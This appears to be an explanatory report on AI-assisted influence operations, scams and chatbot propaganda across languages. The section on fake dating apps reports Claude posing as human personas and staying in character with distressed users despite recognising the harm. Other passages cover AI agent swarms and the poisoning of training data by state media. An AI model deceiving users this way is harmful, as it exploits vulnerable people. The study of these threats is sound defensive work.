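Sandu's party, the pro-European Party of Action and Solidarity, won just over half the vote and kept its majority in parliament. The result is consistent with Russian propaganda having had a limited effect but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows how people would have voted without the propaganda. Moldovan officials also accused Russia of buying votes and planning unrest. Any effect of the articles would be hard to separate from the effects of those efforts or of other pro-Russian content, such as that published by the Pravda network of websites.

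The timing limited what Anthropic's safeguards could do. The company's report covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so it shut down the editor's account at least two months after the vote. The public learned of the case almost a year after the vote.

### Domestic operators in Bangladesh and Kenya

People inside a country have an interest in its elections and usually speak its languages. The Bengali fake-news operation described earlier is the clearest example of a domestic operator using AI in the audience's language. Its stories accused the Awami League's opponents of being foreign agents or wanting Taliban-style rule. The targets included the Bangladesh Nationalist Party, the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami, student protest leaders and the interim government.

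The operator also wrote a program to schedule YouTube videos a month or more in advance. The operator could then keep repeating the same accusations with very little work, though the videos could not respond to the day's news. Anthropic found videos matching the operation's output on several Bangladeshi channels but found no evidence that they spread further.

Bangladesh held a general election in February 2026. The Awami League was barred from taking part, and the Bangladesh Nationalist Party won. Some of the videos may have appeared during the campaign, since they attacked the interim government that organised the vote. But Anthropic does not date them or connect them to the election, so the result is not evidence of whether they worked.

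The Kenyan operator who asked for tweets in batches of 50 was working ahead of the 2027 general election. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed the opposition coalition was falling apart. The operator had already decided on the messages and used Claude to make them sound like spontaneous comments from ordinary people.

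Anthropic thinks the operator was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition but found no evidence of government involvement. It rated the campaign Category One, with no real people reached. The investigation started with a tip from OpenAI, which had seen the activity return to its platform after a ban. An operator working in any language who loses access to one company's model can switch to another's.

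| Case | Operator | Output language | Known spread | Time to public exposure | Election outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Commercial seller, allegedly Turkish | Not stated | Category Two | Four months after registration of the fake news site | Election not yet held |
| Moldova | Former editor at a Russian state outlet | Russian | One matched post with about 2,090 views; similar headlines on RIA Novosti | Almost a year after the vote | Pro-European party kept its majority |
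| Bangladesh | One domestic operator | Bengali | Category Three | Unknown, as the stories are undated | No established link to a vote |
| Kenya | One domestic operator | Not stated; English hashtags | Category One | Before the vote | Election due in 2027 |

The exposure times do not measure how long it took to correct the individual stories. Anthropic does not report whether or when fact-checkers corrected them, and a voter who believed one in May might not hear about a report published in September.

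### What makes Mali and Ethiopia vulnerable

In Bangladesh and Kenya, single operators used scripts and templates. AI could add to a much larger organisation where a government or armed group already has people who spread its messages. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026) considers this possibility in Mali and Ethiopia. It draws on existing research to assess future risks, and does not measure an AI campaign in either country or examine a particular election.

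In Mali, the army, Tuareg-led movements, the jihadist group JNIM, foreign governments and private contractors promote competing accounts of the war, which journalists have difficulty checking. In one survey of Malian journalists and media workers, about 68% worried about censorship or censored themselves, especially on security and justice. People posting from conflict zones fill some of the gap, but they often rely on unconfirmed accounts and unverifiable images. Malians abroad also post a great deal. Readers could therefore find it hard to tell an invented witness from a real one.

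Ethiopia's government is better organised. During the 2020–2022 Tigray war, the government and its supporters ran coordinated Twitter campaigns for audiences at home and abroad. Researchers have since described a government "media army", paid activists and influencers, and official use of fact-checking language. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that AI would add to this system rather than replace it. Some evidence suggests this has begun. AI-generated images, video, voices and music promoting Ethiopia's campaign for access to the Red Sea have circulated on X and TikTok, and former officials have helped spread some of them.

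Online propaganda also has limited direct reach in both countries. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 36% of people in its Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Radio was the most widely used source of news in the 38 African countries that the polling organisation Afrobarometer surveyed in 2024 and 2025.

Schroeder and colleagues argue that limited internet access may concentrate the harm instead of preventing it. The people who are online include many of the journalists, officials, teachers and religious leaders who influence everyone else. If a presenter repeats a false story on the radio, listeners don't see the suspicious account it came from or any label or correction on the original post. The argument is plausible, but the same people could also filter out false stories, and the study has no data on which happens more often. The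 Central African case shows that an operator can also reach radio listeners directly by supplying a station.

### How scarce data affects both sides

Propagandists and moderators both suffer from the shortage of African-language data, which Schroeder and colleagues call a "double asymmetry". A model with little knowledge of Tigrinya may write propaganda full of mistakes that expose a fake persona. But a moderation system with the same weakness may miss coordinated campaigns and coded hate speech in Tigrinya, or flag innocent posts. Both tasks require knowledge of local history and current slang as well as grammar, because political language depends on them.

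Dahir's Somali experiment fits the first half of this argument, since three of the four models wrote no coherent harmful answers. But the two weaknesses don't necessarily cancel out, because a propagandist can work around a weak model, for instance by hiring a local speaker to correct the text, mixing languages, using pictures or publishing in French or English, while moderators have to deal with whatever language the propagandist chooses. The shortage therefore probably hurts defenders more, at least when the attacker has some money or local support.

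The balance between producing and detecting propaganda could change as models improve. Propagandists can use a model that writes persuasive Amharic as soon as it is available. The same model should also be better at recognising Amharic propaganda, but this helps readers only if a platform or fact-checker uses it for that.

Schroeder and colleagues expect people and AI to divide the work for now. In Ethiopia, a model might translate a message between Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya and English and produce dozens of versions, while local supporters choose the ones that sound right and post them from real accounts. The researchers cite an earlier state-backed campaign that published more articles after adopting AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. Operations that use real accounts are also harder to identify than networks of fake ones.

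### Whether AI swarms are in use

Schroeder and colleagues reserve the term "malicious AI swarm" for a group of AI agents that keep some identity or role over time, share information, adapt to what happens and divide up the work of a campaign with some independence from people. A large volume of AI text does not meet this definition, nor do a thousand accounts reposting on a schedule.

The researchers describe four levels of automation. At the lowest level, people use AI to write or translate messages. At the next, people direct a set of fake personas. At the third, agents work with less supervision and adjust messages and targets in response to engagement. At the highest, agents also change the campaign's intermediate goals. The researchers regard this last level as speculative.

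The Moldovan and Kenyan cases belong at the lowest level of this scale. The Malaysian platform fits the second level best. It automated the warm-up and view counts of many accounts, but Anthropic does not describe those accounts as changing tactics on their own.

The study finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, though the researchers note that the necessary components already exist and are becoming easier to get. The lack of evidence is only partly reassuring, because a swarm could run on open-weight models, where developers cannot see it, and a platform may not be able to distinguish a well-run swarm from a group of real supporters.

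### Why counts of election deepfakes mislead

A deepfake is AI-generated or AI-altered audio, video or imagery that makes someone appear to say or do something they did not. Comparing markets using lists of election deepfakes by country can be misleading because the lists depend heavily on press coverage. A deepfake usually gets listed only if someone notices it, a journalist or fact-checker writes about it, and the list's compilers find and understand the article, all of which are more likely in English.

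If $N$ is the true number of deepfakes and $p$ is the chance that one enters the list, the expected count is

$$\text{count} = N \times p$$

Suppose a country with a large English-language press has 40 election deepfakes, and 80% of them are listed. Another country has 200, but only 10% are listed. The list would show 32 for the first and 20 for the second, although the second actually has five times as many deepfakes.

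English-language research on AI and disinformation has a similar bias. A systematic review by Grub and Humprecht (2025), cited by Schroeder and colleagues, found that it concentrated on events centred on the United States and included little about Africa. People who compile lists of deepfakes often rely on the same researchers and news outlets, though the review did not examine those lists.

Comparing two lists of election deepfakes can help estimate how many are missing from both. If one list contains 20 deepfakes, the other contains 15 and 12 appear on both, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 12, or 25. This works only if the lists are independent. Two lists drawn from the press will tend to contain the same famous cases, which makes the estimate too low. Both will also miss recordings that circulate only in private groups on WhatsApp, which political parties in Ghana and Nigeria have used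 in their election campaigns.

Even a complete list of deepfakes would need a sensible unit for counting them. The Bengali operation could count as one case, as 300 stories, or as the number of videos its operator uploaded. It might not count at all, because an invented news report is not a deepfake unless it imitates a real person. The list would also leave out most of what the Malaysian platform did, since fake accounts, false views and rewritten articles are not deepfakes.

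Researchers could compare languages by having native speakers check random samples of political posts in each one by the same rules. They could then estimate how common AI-made falsehoods were on public platforms, but would need separate surveys to find out what people had heard in private messages or on the radio. Counting the operations that AI developers expose would be a worse basis for comparison, since each developer sees only its own users.

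## AI-assisted scams across languages

Scammers who target people abroad have many of the same problems as propagandists, such as writing convincingly in another language and keeping invented personas consistent. Scams are easier to measure, though, because victims lose money and some report it. Fraud figures can therefore help test the common claim that AI has removed a language barrier that once protected speakers of languages like Japanese from foreign criminals.

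### Ping, zing and sting

OpenAI divides scams into three stages, which it calls the ping, the zing and the sting. The ping is the first contact, such as a text message, an advert or a reply to someone's Facebook post. The zing is emotional pressure. Romance scammers try to make the target fall in love, while others, for example, appeal to greed by promising high pay for trivial tasks or frighten the target by threatening legal trouble over an unpaid bill. The sting is the demand for money.

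Scammers did all this by letter and telegram in the nineteenth century. AI mainly makes the writing quicker, but it can also write messages from several made-up people. OpenAI saw a user in a 2025 fake-job scam ask for a group conversation in which imaginary workers discussed their earnings, apparently to encourage the real people in the group.

### Date Bait

In February 2026, OpenAI described a romance scam it named "Date Bait", which targeted Indonesian men. The operators were very likely in Cambodia, where Chinese-led criminal groups run many such scams. At least one operator gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

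The operators used ChatGPT to write adverts for "Klub Romantis", a supposed high-end dating and escort service. They paid social media companies to show the adverts to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts linked to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked the men to choose from a menu of women and relationships, then sent them to Telegram with a promotional code. OpenAI thinks the targeted adverts did much to bring people in.

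On Telegram, the man received both automated replies and messages from human staff using ChatGPT. The receptionist's messages became more romantic and sexual, and the receptionist then invited him to join a dating site called "LoveCode" or "SexAction". There he saw profiles of "available girls" and a stream of AI-written announcements congratulating imaginary clients on their prizes. A "mentor" then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing him to complete a series of increasingly expensive "missions", such as buying a VIP card, backing a woman in a competition or paying a hotel deposit.

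The staff called the final demand the "kill" and invented fees for it, such as a "verification deposit". They had ChatGPT produce daily reports that listed each target with an estimated kill value. In one letter, the scammers told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah (about $1,200, although OpenAI's caption gives $12,000) to correct a data-processing error. When a victim had nothing more to send, they blocked him and marked the case as closed.

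The scam centre still employed Indonesian speakers. ChatGPT translated between them and their Chinese-speaking supervisors, and also helped with messages to targets.

OpenAI estimates that the scam was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this, and the scam's workers may exaggerate to their bosses. The claims are at least compatible, since 200 victims a month losing $1,200 each would bring in $8,000 a day.

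### The same work in English

OpenAI exposed a second Cambodian operation, "False Witness", in the same report. It targeted English speakers who had already lost money to fraud and offered to recover the money.

| | Date Bait | False Witness |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Indonesian men | English-speaking fraud victims |
| First contact | Adverts for a dating club, then a chatbot | Posts and adverts for at least six fake law firms |
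| Emotional pressure | Flirtation, then a "mentor" | Reassurance from invented lawyers and a fake FBI website |
| Demand for money | "Missions", then invented fees | A 15% "service fee", deposits and consultation fees |
| Translation | Between supervisors and workers, and for some messages to targets | Messages to and from targets |
| Claimed scale | Hundreds of targets at a time, thousands of dollars a day | Thousands of dollars from individual victims |

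The evidence for the scale of False Witness also comes from the scammers' own messages, although the FBI and a law firm they impersonated issued public warnings about the scam.

Translation was the most common use of ChatGPT in False Witness. The scammers asked for replies in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer. So they relied on AI for the target's language at least as much as the Date Bait operators did, and that language was English, where safeguards are usually strongest. A sentence explaining a 15% fee is harmless in itself, so a model has little reason to refuse to translate it into any language. But ChatGPT also produced a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association, even though a request for one is much more suspicious.

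Other Cambodian scams used several languages. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a group that OpenAI banned in February 2025, which translated and wrote comments in Japanese, Chinese and English. OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) describes another that translated between Urdu and English for fake jobs in which the "employee" had to pay to collect any earnings.

Criminal groups can also get language skills by recruiting people, sometimes forcing them to work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet that advertised "chatter" jobs with free flights, meals and visas. Its managers used ChatGPT to translate messages between staff, and kept records of workers' debts and fines. Some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not establish what happened to any particular worker, and does not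 say whether recruiters chose people for the languages they spoke.

### The language-barrier argument

Few foreign criminals could write Japanese well enough to defraud people in Japan, and readers could spot the clumsy sentences of those who tried. English speakers never had much of this protection, because so many people around the world write English. If AI can now produce fluent Japanese for almost nothing, Japan should lose more from it than the United States.

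This argument concerns what models are able to write, so it would hold even if every model refused harmful requests equally often in all languages. It also does not require criminals to stop targeting one country in order to target another, since the total amount of fraud could grow.

Phishing emails pretend to come from a bank or another trusted organisation in order to steal passwords or card details. In *PhishLLM*, Meléndez, Ptaszynski and Masui had language models produce realistic phishing emails in Japanese, and noted that most research on detecting such emails covers only English. In its malware bulletin *2026年3月 マルウェア検出状況* (2026), Canon Marketing Japan warns that AI is making "suspicious Japanese" useless as a warning sign. This is plausible, but the company sells security software and does not measure how the Japanese in phishing emails has changed.

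### Phishing in Japan

The Council of Anti-Phishing Japan, whose members include banks and other businesses, has collected reports from the public since 2005. Takahiro Kato, who chairs its steering committee, gave the yearly figures in a presentation on the state of phishing, *フィッシング詐欺の現状と対策* (Kato, 2026). The loss columns are in billions of yen.

| Year | Phishing reports | Growth on previous year | Online banking theft | Card fraud |
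|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 55,787 | – | 2.5 | 27.4 |
| 2020 | 224,676 | 4.0 times | 1.1 | 25.3 |
| 2021 | 526,504 | 2.3 times | 0.8 | 33.0 |
| 2022 | 968,832 | 1.8 times | 1.5 | 43.7 |
| 2023 | 1,196,390 | 1.2 times | 8.7 | 54.1 |
| 2024 | 1,718,036 | 1.4 times | 8.7 | 55.5 |
| 2025 | 2,454,297 | 1.4 times | 10.4 | 51.1 |

Reports rose about seventeenfold in the three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and about two and a half times in the three years after. The later increase was larger in absolute terms, at almost 1.5 million reports compared with 0.9 million. Good machine translation existed before ChatGPT, so the timing is stronger evidence against chatbots as the original cause than against translation software.

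Comparing Japan with the rest of the world gives the language-barrier argument more support. The industry coalition APWG counted about 3.8 million phishing attacks worldwide in 2025, hardly more than the 3.76 million in 2024, while Japanese reports grew by 43%. The two series can diverge for reasons unrelated to crime, since APWG counts fake websites and the Japanese council counts reports, but something specific to Japan probably changed.

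Japanese online brokerages had strict checks on withdrawals, but some let customers buy and sell shares with only a password. As Kato explains, criminals first bought shares in a thinly traded company. They then logged in to other people's accounts with stolen passwords, sold the victims' shares and used the proceeds to buy the same company's stock at a high price. This pushed the price up, and the criminals sold their own shares at a profit. The unauthorised trades were worth about 739 billion yen in 2025, much more than the victims lost.

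Criminals could also buy much of what they needed. DEVCORE's *Beyond CoGUI* examined FishingMaster, a business that sold ready-made phishing sites. Its developer knew that the sites regularly appeared in the Japanese council's warnings. Clients of such a service presumably need to write little Japanese.

In February 2026 phishing reports fell by 145,254 from January, to 57,096, though AI models wrote Japanese as well as they had in January. The council gave two reasons for the fall. In late January, an operation abroad had disabled botnets and residential proxies, which are networks of hijacked devices that criminals use to send messages and hide their location. Many senders also seem to have stopped for the Lunar New Year.

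Mail from China that apparently passed through these networks fell from 69.7% of the total to 5.2% in February. If the same percentages apply to the reports, this channel accounts for about 95% of the fall. The volume of phishing therefore depended much more on how scammers sent it than on how they wrote it.

Reports capture only some attacks. Canon Marketing Japan's software detected slightly more phishing in February than in January, perhaps because criminals had switched to methods that people notice less. But emailexpert's *Japan's anti-phishing council ties June surge to hijacked ISP mailboxes* (2026) puts June reports at 72,370, still only about a third of the monthly average for 2025. Even that figure included a surge from email accounts that criminals had hijacked at Japanese internet providers. Worldwide, APWG (2026) recorded a 10.1% rise in attacks between the first and second quarters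 of the year.

Losses followed a different pattern from reports. Theft from online bank accounts rose almost sixfold in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The timing fits the argument, but Kato attributes the growth partly to real-time phishing, in which the victim enters the bank's one-time code on a fake site and the criminal uses it on the real site before it expires. Hijacked devices also contributed. About 3 billion yen of the losses in 2024, roughly a third, involved residential proxies, according to the Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Promoting Public-Private Collaboration to Counter Cyberattacks That Abuse Household IoT Devices* (2026).

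Phishing is also a poor test of the argument because it needs little writing. Kato shows that senders reuse the same text and change only the company name. A criminal who wants to send a million emails needs one good paragraph of Japanese, and could always have paid someone to write it or copied it from a real bank.

AI should make more difference to scams that need weeks of conversation with each victim, and Japanese police figures are at least consistent with this. MLex's *Japan ransomware cases, internet-enabled fraud losses hit records* (2026) reports that losses from all internet-enabled fraud in the first half of 2026 rose 45% from a year earlier, to a record 176 billion yen ($1.1 billion). Phishing reports were far below their 2025 level for part of that period, so other kinds of fraud probably drove the rise. The total does not show how many of the criminals were foreign or used AI.

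### Romance bots and fake dating apps

The clearest evidence that AI helps criminals converse in Japanese is a Telegram bot that Anthropic (2025) described in August. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, and its makers marketed it to romance scammers targeting the United States, Japan and South Korea. They offered several AI models through it and advertised Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence. Most of the bot's own messages were in Chinese. Anthropic says the bot let non-native speakers write persuasive messages without the usual linguistic warning signs, but gives no figures for victims or losses.

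Other scammers use AI for the first contact. *Fauxmantic Overtures* (le Roux, 2026) reports that a Chinese-operated scam used AI-generated or AI-enhanced pictures and videos of fake dating candidates to attract social media users looking for a partner. Pictures need no translation, so scammers can reuse them in any country.

Anthropic found that by April 2026 a Chinese app studio had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps, including LUMA and KIRA, and to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person.

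The apps claimed to be fully human, but only about a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people. The studio paid them to do what Claude could not, such as appear on live video calls and follow users on social media. Another company's model suggested three replies at a time, and the worker tapped one. Users got a limited number of matches and messages and paid for more with in-app coins. The studio instructed the personas never to reveal that they were automated. Its software also faked likes and visitors and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

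Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few cases it recognised the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but it continued to play the part. The instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Anthropic names the United States as the target country and mentions no other target language, so the conversations were presumably in English and weak safeguards in a smaller language were not the cause.

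Human workers have run much the same business in Chinese. According to Caixin Global's *Dating Apps Build a Business Around Catfishing Older Men* (2026), the operators of an app called Zhilian recruited women, trained them with fake profiles and stories, and had them feign relationships with men to get them to buy virtual gifts. In April 2026, courts found that the scheme had taken over 34 million yuan from more than 7,000 victims, an average of just under 5,000 yuan each. The courts sentenced over 100 people. Zhilian needed a large staff who spoke its victims' language, whereas the studio behind the AI dating apps could reach Americans from China with far fewer English speakers, although it still needed some people for the video calls.

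### Cloned voices and deepfake video

Voice-cloning software imitates a particular person from recordings, which lets a criminal telephone someone in the voice of a relative or a manager. It is easy to confuse with "voice phishing", which has increased in Japan since autumn 2024. In the version Kato describes, a caller pretending to be from a bank rings a company and asks for an employee's email address. The caller then sends a link and talks the employee through entering the company's banking details and one-time code on a fake site. Kato does not mention cloned voices, and any person or software that speaks convincing Japanese could make these calls.

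The best-documented loss from a deepfake occurred in early 2024, when an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, joined a video meeting with deepfakes that looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee transferred HK$200 million, about US$25 million. The case shows that deepfakes can support a very large fraud outside English-speaking countries, but it is weak evidence about scams in local languages, because staff at an international company may well hold such meetings in English.

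In a Chinese case from 2026, scammers used their victims' own language. According to KOCPC (2026), they filled livestreams with AI-generated dating videos aimed at middle-aged and older women. The men in the videos had backgrounds invented to appeal to this audience, such as being a retired official. Police took criminal measures against 29 people linked to a matchmaking company in Sichuan. The suspects were apparently working in their own country, so they used AI to create attractive faces rather than to communicate in a language they didn't know.

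Voice cloning also works in at least some languages other than English. Anthropic found that a user linked to an Iranian surveillance unit had cloned the voices of three Iranian writers, though for propaganda rather than fraud. Reliable figures for losses to voice-cloning scams in smaller languages are scarce, partly because victims may never learn that the voice was artificial, in which case police would record an ordinary telephone scam.

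## Chatbots that repeat propaganda more often in some languages

A propagandist can also reach a chatbot's users without using the chatbot. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) describes how NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked Mistral's chatbot, Vibe, whether millions of Taiwanese citizens had signed an online petition to impeach their president. Vibe answered in English that there was no credible evidence of such a petition, but in Mandarin it said yes and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency.

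A false claim can travel from a propagandist to a chatbot's user in four steps:

1. The operator publishes the claim on a large number of web pages, often in several languages.
2. A chatbot that can search the web finds those pages when someone asks about the subject. Alternatively, an AI developer collects them as training text and a model learns from them.
3. A user asks about the claim. If few reliable outlets have covered it in the user's language, the operator's pages may be most of what is available.
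4. The chatbot repeats the claim, sometimes without naming the source.

A chatbot can pick up a new page quickly through search, but its developer can block the website. Material takes longer to reach a chatbot through training and is harder to remove. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that removing what a model has learned requires expensive retraining.

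Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests doesn't help here, because the user is asking an honest question. Language also matters more directly than in the earlier cases. The person who reads the answer also writes the prompt, usually in their own language, so if a chatbot answers badly in Mandarin, it is mostly Mandarin speakers who get those answers.

### NewsGuard's language audits

In the best-known comparison of languages, NewsGuard's *AI's Multilingual Failure* (2025), analysts tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, on false claims in the news. The failure rate was 55% in Russian, 51% in Chinese, 48% in Spanish, 43% in English and German, 39% in Italian and 34% in French. The test used 30 prompts and produced 2,100 answers, 300 per language, according to The Day After AI's *AI's Misinformation Crisis*.

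The failure rates in NewsGuard's *January 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor* (2025) include both false claims and non-responses, so a chatbot that declines to discuss Taiwan in Chinese counts as failing even if it repeats no false claim. NewsGuard's published summary doesn't separate the two by language. Russian had a 55% failure rate, so its share of false answers was at most 55%.

Non-answers were probably common at the time. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), false answers alone rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the rise to developers making chatbots decline fewer questions and letting them search the web. The rate was still above 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

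NewsGuard says the languages differ because models favour whatever content is most available in each one, and state media dominate in Russian and Chinese. This fits the results for Russian and Chinese, which were the two worst, but not the others. Spanish has many independent newspapers, and English did worse than French and Italian. With 300 answers per language, the five-point gap between Spanish and English could easily be chance. The 12-point gap between Russian and English is less likely to be chance, though the answers came from the same small set of prompts and chatbots. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it licenses data to AI companies to help them reduce misinformation.

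Its July 2026 audit is the most recent to compare languages. It covers only English and Mandarin, but it measures false answers separately from non-answers. Lin and Blachez tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China social media users. For each claim, they wrote a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone who wanted to spread it. When asked the neutral and leading questions, the chatbots gave false information 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. The earlier figure of 51% for Chinese was based on different claims and a different definition of failure, so the drop to 33% is not evidence that chatbots improved.

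Eight of the 11 chatbots did worse in Mandarin, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. The results for individual chatbots are very uncertain because each gave only 20 such answers per language. Meta AI had one of the largest gaps, with 10% in English and 25% in Mandarin, a difference of three answers.

The subject of the claim made more difference than the language. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained false information.

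| Prompt language | Claims about the West | Claims about Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| English | 15 | 33 |
| Mandarin | 25 | 38 |

Lin and Blachez suggest that foreign media report little of Taiwan's local news, which leaves Chinese state media as the main source. Each column covers only five claims, so one or two unusual ones could explain some of the difference. Language had a larger effect on tone. Stock propaganda phrases, such as the statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China, appeared in 18% of the Mandarin answers and 7% of the English ones.

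### The Pravda network

Xinhua writes for human readers, but some researchers believe the Pravda network exists mainly to influence AI. The network, also known as Portal Kombat, is a group of Russian websites that copy posts from state media, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and official sites. It relies heavily on machine translation, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025). The French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing.

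By 28 October 2026, the Pravda network had published at least 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages since June 2023, and was adding about 18,000 a day. These figures come from *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026), which describes the records of CheckFirst, a Finnish company that tracks the network. The main English site had 2.4 million articles, and the Spanish, French, German and US editions had between 0.8 and 1.1 million each. The other 83 sites therefore averaged roughly 100,000 articles, which could add a lot to the news available in a small language.

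CheckFirst's count also casts doubt on NewsGuard's earlier figure of 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 alone. After removing possible duplicates, CheckFirst counted only about 3 million from June 2023 to the end of 2024.

In March 2025 CheckFirst found more than 1,900 links to the network's Pravda sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, which chatbots draw on. None of the chatbots CheckFirst tested warned users about Pravda as a source.

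The network's pages also appear in Common Crawl, the web archive that many developers use to train models. DFRLab counted 37 pages from the English Pravda site there in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny share, since each monthly release of the archive contains roughly two billion items.

Models do not necessarily learn the text in Common Crawl's archive. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening of an article from RT, a Russian state outlet, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The same test reproduced no text from another Russian propaganda site, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so DFRLab could not test whether models had memorised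 those.

### Deliberate seeding or missing sources

The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, calls the deliberate seeding of AI systems "LLM grooming". According to Meduza (2025), the group concluded that the Pravda network's main goal was probably to influence AI rather than human readers. The main evidence that this works is a March 2025 audit, *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), which found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

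In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised that audit for using obscure prompts, not publishing all of them, and failing to separate claims that chatbots repeated from claims they flagged as disinformation. They proposed that chatbots cite the network because of data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover.

To test this, the researchers gave four chatbots 13 prompts in English. Five came from NewsGuard's audit, five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, and three concerned broad claims that major media had already debunked. They repeated each prompt four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Fourteen of those 34 were responses to NewsGuard's prompts, and the other 20 were responses to the prompts based on obscure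 stories. None of the 96 answers about the widely debunked claims cited a Pravda site.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful seeding would have produced citations across all kinds of prompt. Whether it would depends on what counts as success, because a network that floods the web will have most effect on subjects that few other sources cover. Citations on obscure subjects would therefore be expected under both explanations. The researchers acknowledge that a campaign could target these data voids, but consider it unlikely here because the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Their test also provides little evidence about training, since a chatbot can absorb a claim without citing a source.

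Later tests used different kinds of questions. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), commissioned by the Global Disinformation Index, deliberately used subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media ignore. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran. InternetUA (2026) reports that Demos, a British think tank, tested chatbots with claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. For *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) automatically generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine.

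| Test | Chatbots or models | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDI | 2 | 256 | Claude stated the claim as true in about 20% of answers, Mistral in about 34% |
| Demos | 5 | 3,000 | About one in six supported or amplified the claim; 52% refuted it |
| NPR | 6 | 180 | About three-quarters debunked the claim |
| Greene and Shapiro | 5 | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives, and fewer on ordinary news questions |

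Rates were high in GDI's test and low in Greene and Shapiro's, which supports the idea that chatbots are most vulnerable where coverage is thin. Someone who asks an ordinary question about Ukraine is unlikely to get Kremlin propaganda. NPR found that the chatbots failed less often than search engines, so switching from Google to a chatbot may reduce a person's exposure.

But propagandists can create data voids themselves by inventing events. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye and got a different answer each time, ranging from yes to a statement that there was no evidence. Mainstream media had no stories about the capture because, according to GDI, it had not happened. Lawfare also describes propagandists exploiting data voids. Deliberate seeding and a lack of other sources can therefore both contribute to the same answer. Researchers still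 dispute whether the Pravda network's operators intend to influence AI, and chatbots' answers cannot settle that question.

Blocking the known sites may not stop chatbots from repeating the claims. When GDI excluded 191 sites from Claude's searches, those sites appeared in the results for only one answer, down from 30 out of 34. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is small, but the claims may have been available elsewhere.

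A government that controls its country's media can also influence chatbots without targeting them. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset, matched state-coordinated media. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. They then trained an older open-weight model, Llama 2, on more of this material. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

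Waight and colleagues also found that, across 37 countries, models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. That result is only a correlation, but the Llama experiment shows one way it could arise. The same mechanism could also explain much of NewsGuard's Mandarin result, even without deliberate seeding.

### What this implies for small languages

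Both explanations predict that chatbots will repeat propaganda more often in small languages. A claim that reporters have debunked in English may have no coverage in Khmer, and a few thousand translated articles would make up a larger share of Khmer news than of English news. But neither side has tested this, because Alyukov and colleagues and NPR used only English prompts, and all seven of NewsGuard's languages have plenty of text online.

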